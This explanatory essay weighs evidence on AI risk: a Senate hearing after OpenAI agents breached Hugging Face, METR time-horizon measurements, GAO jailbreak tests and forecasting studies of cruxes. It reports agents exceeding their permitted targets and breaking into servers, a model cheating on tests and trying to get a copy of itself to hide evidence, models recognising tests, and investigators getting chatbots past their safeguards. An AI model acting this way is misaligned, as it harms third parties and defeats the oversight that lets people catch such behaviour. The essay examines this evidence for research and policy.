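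The senators' positions differed widely at the hearing on 30 September. Hawley, a Republican who chairs the subcommittee, wanted AI companies to pay for any damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), this put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had testified in 2023, declined an invitation to this hearing.

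Hardly anyone at the hearing disputed what the agents had done. The main argument was about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. More evidence about OpenAI's agents can't settle what China's government would do. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

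OpenAI's own measures had a more immediate effect. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its newest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. It attributed its tighter safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident.

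OpenAI also adopted a rule that when a monitor raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is far more specific than DuPont's pledge on CFCs, because it states a trigger, an action and a deadline. But OpenAI wrote the rule, can change it, and judges its own compliance.

The White House accord commits six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

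The courts might produce firmer evidence. Schneier on Security asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the federal computer crime law, and compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experiment that got loose on the early internet in 1988. One obstacle is that criminal laws traditionally require proof of what a person meant to do, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators. That requirement is awkward to apply to the actions of an autonomous system. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

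The lawsuit avoids part of this difficulty because it is a civil case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-access law. It wants a court order that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and it isn't asking for money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". If the group wins, the order would bind only OpenAI, though other companies would probably pay attention to how the court dealt with intent.

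## Tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave

Incidents like the Hugging Face breach are unplanned, and outsiders learn about them mostly from what the companies disclose. With a test, researchers can choose the question beforehand and repeat the test on each new AI system. To settle arguments as thermometers eventually did for global warming, a test needs some of the same properties. A degree meant the same thing in 1900 as in 1988, the readings went back about a century, and researchers didn't need an oil company's permission to take them.

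The closest thing in AI is the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, the non-profit that investigated the breach.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores were rising quickly but it was hard to tell what they meant in practice.

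METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

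chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time humans take, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives a success rate of one half. With a horizon of two hours and *b* equal to 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who already knows the project might need much less time.

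### From minutes to a working week

METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks:

| AI system | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
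| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered the values for recent models somewhat but did not change the overall trend.

The latest update, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

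If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown almost 700-fold since GPT-4. Even if that figure were ten times too high, the increase would still be almost 70-fold. The series is therefore good evidence that AI systems have become far better at the kind of task METR uses, but it is a much less reliable measure of how good a particular model is.

### Three values for one model

To place a model on the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

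The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's David Rein warned readers to take the measurement noise seriously. Also in February, METR (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the older set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Many of the 14 tasks were security puzzles and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. A company could raise its models' scores by training them on more tasks of that kind, without making them better at much else.

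The unit can also change. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. Researchers also had to correct the temperature record, but they could go back to the old readings. METR recalculated only 14 of its 33 earlier estimates, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the models.

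The worst problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the Hugging Face attack. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

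| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, the ones METR needs most.

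The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, the trend would take about a year and a half to rise that much. METR didn't consider any of the values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

By September METR was relying on several kinds of evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a machine-learning speed competition and a set of conceptual arguments. That may give a fuller picture of one model, but it doesn't produce a single number that people can track for decades.

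### Two scores on the same day

A model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software that connects it to the test and controls what the model can remember. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra, both published on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

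With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that the tester can't read, and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. It cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because each model gets the same help, but the other score is probably closer to what a customer can get from Astra. Meteorologists had a similar problem, since a thermometer in the sun shows a higher temperature than one in the shade, and they agreed to put thermometers in ventilated white boxes. AI researchers have no such agreement that covers all their tests, so a company can quote the higher score and a critic the lower one.

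The best AI system scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March, so progress was very fast by either measure. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, still disputed in September that Astra was artificial general intelligence. The score could hardly settle the dispute, because the two sides had never agreed that passing this test would count.

### Do the trends hold outside the tests?

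In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam made the best case against the time horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that the charts may be right about the benchmarks, but argues that they greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

His evidence comes from AI companies' records of how their own researchers use AI agents. The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of at most about tenfold, because experts who know a project work faster than the people METR times.

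A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so the gap would not last long if both measures grew at the same rate. More importantly, Naam claims that their growth rates differ. He says OpenAI's figure for real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The 80% threshold makes agents look especially bad at real work, though. If more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible or too vague, no agent can reach 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

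OpenAI's agents have clearly improved at research tasks that would take a person two to eight hours, though they still complete fewer than half of them. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites company figures showing that the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% by the November update. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they assign as the models improved. If they assigned harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

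By these numbers, the 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI is very roughly three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The difference also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

METR's own results support part of Naam's argument. Its agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did badly on the tasks requiring judgement in the November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these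 additions and wasn't surprised by the results.

Another new benchmark, GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is designed to imitate long professional tasks in 11 fields. The highest score was 12%, for Claude Opus 5.5, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report. But SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered some of the scores. Without the three fields where the filters were triggered, Astra moves from third place to first. A low score can therefore mean either that a model can't do a task or that its developer prevents it from doing the task.

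Naam is probably right that nobody should read "a working week" as a description of what AI can do in an office. His data are weaker evidence that progress is slow, because they cover only a few months and the tasks may have changed in that time. Both sides could accept every figure here and still disagree about how soon AI's progress in coding will extend to tasks that need judgement.

### Who controls the evidence

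METR doesn't sell AI models, but it often needs a company's permission to test them or to publish what it finds. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Opus 5.5.

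The problem was greater in METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying whether AI was speeding up AI development. Some people fear this could become a feedback loop too fast for anyone to control. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but said this figure was very uncertain.

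Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is very worried about such a feedback loop, also thought the debate urgently needed more concrete evidence.

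The redactions matter because there is a rival explanation for the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power, at least, wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check who is right and have to decide how far to trust METR, so the report is not yet a signal.

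### Capability is not yet harm

Even a perfect measurement of what an AI system can do wouldn't be enough to predict a catastrophe. In the 1970s scientists could measure CFCs accumulating in the air, but they needed chemistry to link that to ozone loss. Whether an AI system's abilities lead to catastrophe depends on much less predictable things, such as who gets access to it, what they want, whether safeguards work and how well the target defends itself. For loss of control, it also depends on how the system itself tends to behave.

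Tests of hacking ability come closest to measuring the harm directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a *cyber range*, a simulated company network in which an AI system has to carry out a multi-step attack. Completing the attack is stronger evidence of hacking ability than answering questions about hacking. But a simulation can leave out obstacles a real attacker would face, such as staff who notice the intrusion and disconnect the machines.

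AI companies use results like these to decide when a model has passed a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that is supposed to trigger stronger protections. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI released the model anyway, but restricted the help it gives with hacking.

The designation is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's staff believe the model is very good at hacking, because it brought restrictions and political attention that most companies would rather avoid. Sceptics might still suspect advertising, since "too dangerous to release freely" also sounds impressive. The designation gives little information about how much damage will follow, because defenders can use similar models to find and repair the same flaws.

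### A government auditor tests four chatbots

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without asking permission. They posed as ordinary users and tried to get help with planning a terrorist attack. The GAO released its report on 18 November.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four at first refused some requests or took other protective steps. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". FedScoop's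 *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* adds that outside experts reviewed the plans and confirmed that the explosives would detonate.

The companies replied in writing. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* describes the main objections:

- Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope.
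- OpenAI said the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.
- Google said the tests involved earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards.

OpenAI also gave Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and Astra generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* that the original tests had taken place "months ago on an older version of ChatGPT".

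The GAO's results are very strong evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards on these products. One success would have been enough to show this, and the GAO succeeded with all four chatbots. The results are much weaker evidence that AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, because the GAO, unlike the randomised biology trial, had no comparison group that used only the internet. The tests also provide no evidence about whether AI will escape human control. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, told Cybernews, "This isn't AI coming for us" (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). He was worried about people using AI against each other.

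The GAO's method is independent, unlike METR's, but it has no unit or baseline. The GAO acknowledges that it ran too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the chatbots. It had good reason to keep its prompts secret, but other researchers can't repeat the test without them. About half a year passed between the testing and the public report, long enough for the companies to say that the products had changed.

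Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the investigation, said it showed that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and promised an early hearing in the next Congress. She was already worried, so her reaction doesn't show whether the report persuaded anyone who wasn't.

### Watching how models behave

Other tests measure what models tend to do rather than what they can do. Researchers construct a situation where a model could gain something by deceiving people or disobeying instructions, and count how often it does either.

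After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of this kind. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, exceeded its permitted target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

That is a large improvement on this test, but zero observed failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model passes 100 out of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the breach, and at that scale even a failure rate of one in a thousand would produce dozens of failures. OpenAI also built the model, wrote the test and published the result.

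In 200 GDPx cybersecurity trials, models broke at least one of the task's rules 196 times, according to Tamindir. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because OpenAI's test measures one serious kind of disobedience, while the GDPx figure counts every trial in which a model broke any rule. But someone who saw only one of the two figures could conclude that models almost always obey or almost never do.

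A common objection to behaviour tests is that the situations are contrived. An engineer given an impossible task can normally ask a colleague or give up, but a test may leave the model no sensible option except the forbidden one. The model may also treat an artificial scene as a puzzle to be solved by finding the loophole. Misbehaviour in such tests would reveal little about how the model acts in ordinary work.

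The best reply is that similar behaviour has appeared where nobody set out to provoke it. METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, and the model's cheating interfered with the measurement. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The Hugging Face attack began in an artificial test with impossible tasks, but the agents broke into real servers.

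The objection still limits what the percentages mean. A crash test shows how a car behaves in a collision, but not how often drivers crash. Likewise, the 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol shows the behaviour was easy to produce under those conditions, but it doesn't mean the model exceeded its permissions in half of its ordinary work.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike the weather, an AI system may behave differently if it recognises that someone is measuring it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In one experimental training run at OpenAI in 2025, the rate at which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment.

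These figures count only what a model writes down. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate could be higher. It could also mention the possibility and then act as it would have otherwise, so the rise from 2% to 20.6% doesn't show how many test results are wrong. It does make good behaviour harder to interpret. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it suspects a test could both get a perfect score, so the likelihood ratio of that score between the two explanations could be close to 1.

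METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and would probably catch worse behaviour too. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection.

A sceptic can fairly complain that this makes the warning impossible to refute. If cheating shows that models are dangerous and the absence of cheating shows that they are hiding it, no test result could count in the models' favour. Popper made the same complaint about Adler. An observation and its absence can't both make the same claim more likely under the rules of probability.

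METR's argument avoids the contradiction because it treats visible cheating as evidence of two things, that a model has bad tendencies and that its developer can detect them. When the cheating disappears, there is less reason to believe either claim. Which claim is weakened more depends on whether anyone can rule out concealment by other means. Someone who cites cheating as evidence of danger should accept its disappearance as at least some evidence of safety, unless they can give a specific reason to suspect concealment.

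For now, researchers look for concealment mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. This helped METR and Redwood establish why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to make that reasoning look better, since a model that is punished for writing down a bad intention may just stop writing it down. But this protection depends on every developer continuing to avoid such training. Written reasoning also becomes less informative as models manage harder tasks without writing out the steps, or write in ways that people can't follow.

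Outsiders often can't see a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw reasoning text for GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a confidentiality agreement. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

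## Asking forecasters which signals would change their minds

The two sides of the AI debate had never agreed on what a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would mean. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking both sides in advance which observations would change their minds, and by how much.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put these questions to 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger. Most of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are.

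### Two months of argument

Eleven of the participants, mostly AI safety researchers, were "concerned". The other eleven were sceptics, of whom two were domain experts and nine were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

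In April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well.

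The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the 20-percentage-point gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, also helped pick the concerned group. But the study is a good test of whether evidence could bring together people who start far apart.

### How to score a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of a disputed risk. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, almost all answerable by 2030. The participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe should be if the answer was no.

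A useful crux needs a real chance of going either way, as well as a large effect on the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a score called the *value of information*. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. On average, then, the answer will move her by

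0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points

The study uses a logarithmic version of this, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk and is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%. If *p* is a person's estimate now and *q* is their estimate after learning the answer, the size of the change is

D = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The score is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Alice's crux scores about 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. The best possible question, whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen, would score about 0.217 for her. Her crux therefore provides only 2% of the information she lacks, although the concerned group's better questions score about the same.

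### The strongest crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild".

The median sceptic thought this had a 1% chance of happening and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if it did, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and their estimate of catastrophe, also 25%, would stay the same if it happened. Some in that group would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught it. If 2030 passed without such a finding, the group's median estimate of catastrophe would fall to about 23%.

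To measure the effect on the disagreement, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. They use Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned, as the typical pair for this question (both names are aliases):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

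A yes would widen the gap between Blake's and Yael's forecasts. The gap is expected to shrink only because both think a no is more likely, and a no would reassure Yael. Blake puts the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%. Using that figure, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of their disagreement.

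So the best crux in the study would change forecasters' minds mostly by not happening. With the ozone hole and the COVID-19 counts, by contrast, people accepted a warning after something alarming appeared.

### Why the gap stayed so wide

Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1% or higher, so sceptics with very low estimates must expect most signals to leave those estimates roughly unchanged. The questions also had to resolve by 2030, which leaves 70 years in which a catastrophe might or might not happen.

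But the sceptics' estimates would have stayed far below the concerned group's even after events the sceptics thought very unlikely. One question described two AI-caused disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second killing at least 100,000 or doing $10 billion. After both, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.3%. Many sceptics thought that killing *everyone* would be extremely hard, and a disaster that killed 100,000 people would be only weak evidence against that.

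The headline numbers also make the sceptics look more relaxed than they were. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the researchers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population, the median probabilities were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

Progress in AI's abilities would have changed the sceptics' minds very little. The median sceptic thought it 70% likely that by 2030 AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and gave the same 0.12% chance of catastrophe whether it did or not. METR's time horizon, which may be the best-measured trend in AI, probably measures something these sceptics already expected. Faster American economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group.

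The two groups also trusted different people. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Testimony from a famous AI safety researcher may therefore do little to persuade sceptics in a committee's audience.

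Rosenberg and colleagues also found a deeper difference in how the groups reason. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations.

The participants may have missed the best questions. FRI looked for better ones in another study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) summarises it for readers who want to make their own forecasts. The researchers interviewed AI experts about the paths that could lead to a catastrophe and turned what they heard into forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then said how the answer to each question would change their estimates. On average, the questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, though nobody had designed the popular questions for this purpose. Two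 of the four indicators that FRI picked out as most informative don't resolve until 2050.

### Is the answer yes yet?

As of December 2026, neither METR nor any similar organisation appears to have announced that AI models have all three abilities in the strongest crux. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acquired credentials and computing resources, but OpenAI shut them down once it noticed. A report on one incident is also not the general finding the question requires.

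The wording is very open to interpretation. An AI system might count as avoiding deactivation if it rented servers from several cloud companies, so that one copy could take over when somebody deleted another. It might also count if it hid inside a well-defended private data centre, which would be far harder. The resolution rules let the evaluator decide what counts as "effective", and a panel of experts settles any disagreement between evaluators. A sceptic and a concerned participant could easily have had different feats in mind when they made their forecasts.

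A less prominent question in the study was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after the system showed "power-seeking behavior", such as hacking on its own initiative. This question looks much closer to resolving yes. OpenAI's response in July arguably fits, although stopping a group of agents may not be the same as disabling the model that runs them.

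This was one of the sceptics' five most informative questions, and they had given it a 5% chance. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast would move to 0.2% and the median concerned participant's to 30%. If everyone had updated as they said they would, the breach would have widened the gap by about five points.

### Forecasters who revised their dates

Both groups have had plenty of reason to revise their views of how fast AI is improving. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

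FRI now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly. In 2026 it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, gives the median answers:

| | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI can do eight-hour tasks |
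|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The starting point was 1.5 hours, so all three groups expected the figure to at least double by the end of the year. The benchmark estimates that Ramez Naam criticised in November work out at about six hours for Google's models and almost nine for OpenAI's, at the same 80% success rate. If those estimates are comparable with METR's, AI comfortably beat the year-end forecasts, and OpenAI's models may already have passed the eight-hour mark.

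In 2022, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts, but they now expect AI to reach eight hours sooner. Their median date for artificial general intelligence is also earlier, 2047 compared with 2050. They may not be the same people as in 2022, so this is weak evidence that individuals changed their minds.

Following named individuals avoids that problem. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, only one of the forecasters it tracks moved their date for artificial general intelligence earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, all of those who revised their date moved it earlier. But *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, reports dates only "slightly shorter" than before.

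People do revise their dates, in both directions, but they can expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to cause a catastrophe. Both groups in the 2023 study already thought that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned), but they disagreed about what would follow. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with FRI, similarly reports that people still disagree considerably about what to conclude from tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

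### An hour at Harvard

Argument can shift some people's views quickly without any new measurement. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The event took about an hour.

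*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. But people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one. The average rose by only six points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

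| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Only two experts (20%) moved down, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, and it fits the earlier study, in which dozens of hours of discussion barely moved people who knew the subject. Someone who has already heard an argument has probably taken it into account.

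The audience was unusual. About 180 people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them aren't in the matched sample. The people in the sample started at around 50%, whereas the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. There was no comparison group. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the effect might have disappeared within a week.

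Many legislators probably resemble the newcomers more than the experts, so a persuasive witness might change their minds in an afternoon, and a persuasive sceptic might change them back the next day. The survey can't show whether the people who changed their minds became more accurate.

### What people say they would do

Asking forecasters what would change their minds is useful because they answer before they know what the evidence will show. A sceptic who said in 2023 that a finding would raise their estimate tenfold can't easily claim later that the finding was irrelevant. Their answers also show which evidence isn't worth collecting for persuasion, such as another coding benchmark for people who already expect AI to be good at coding.

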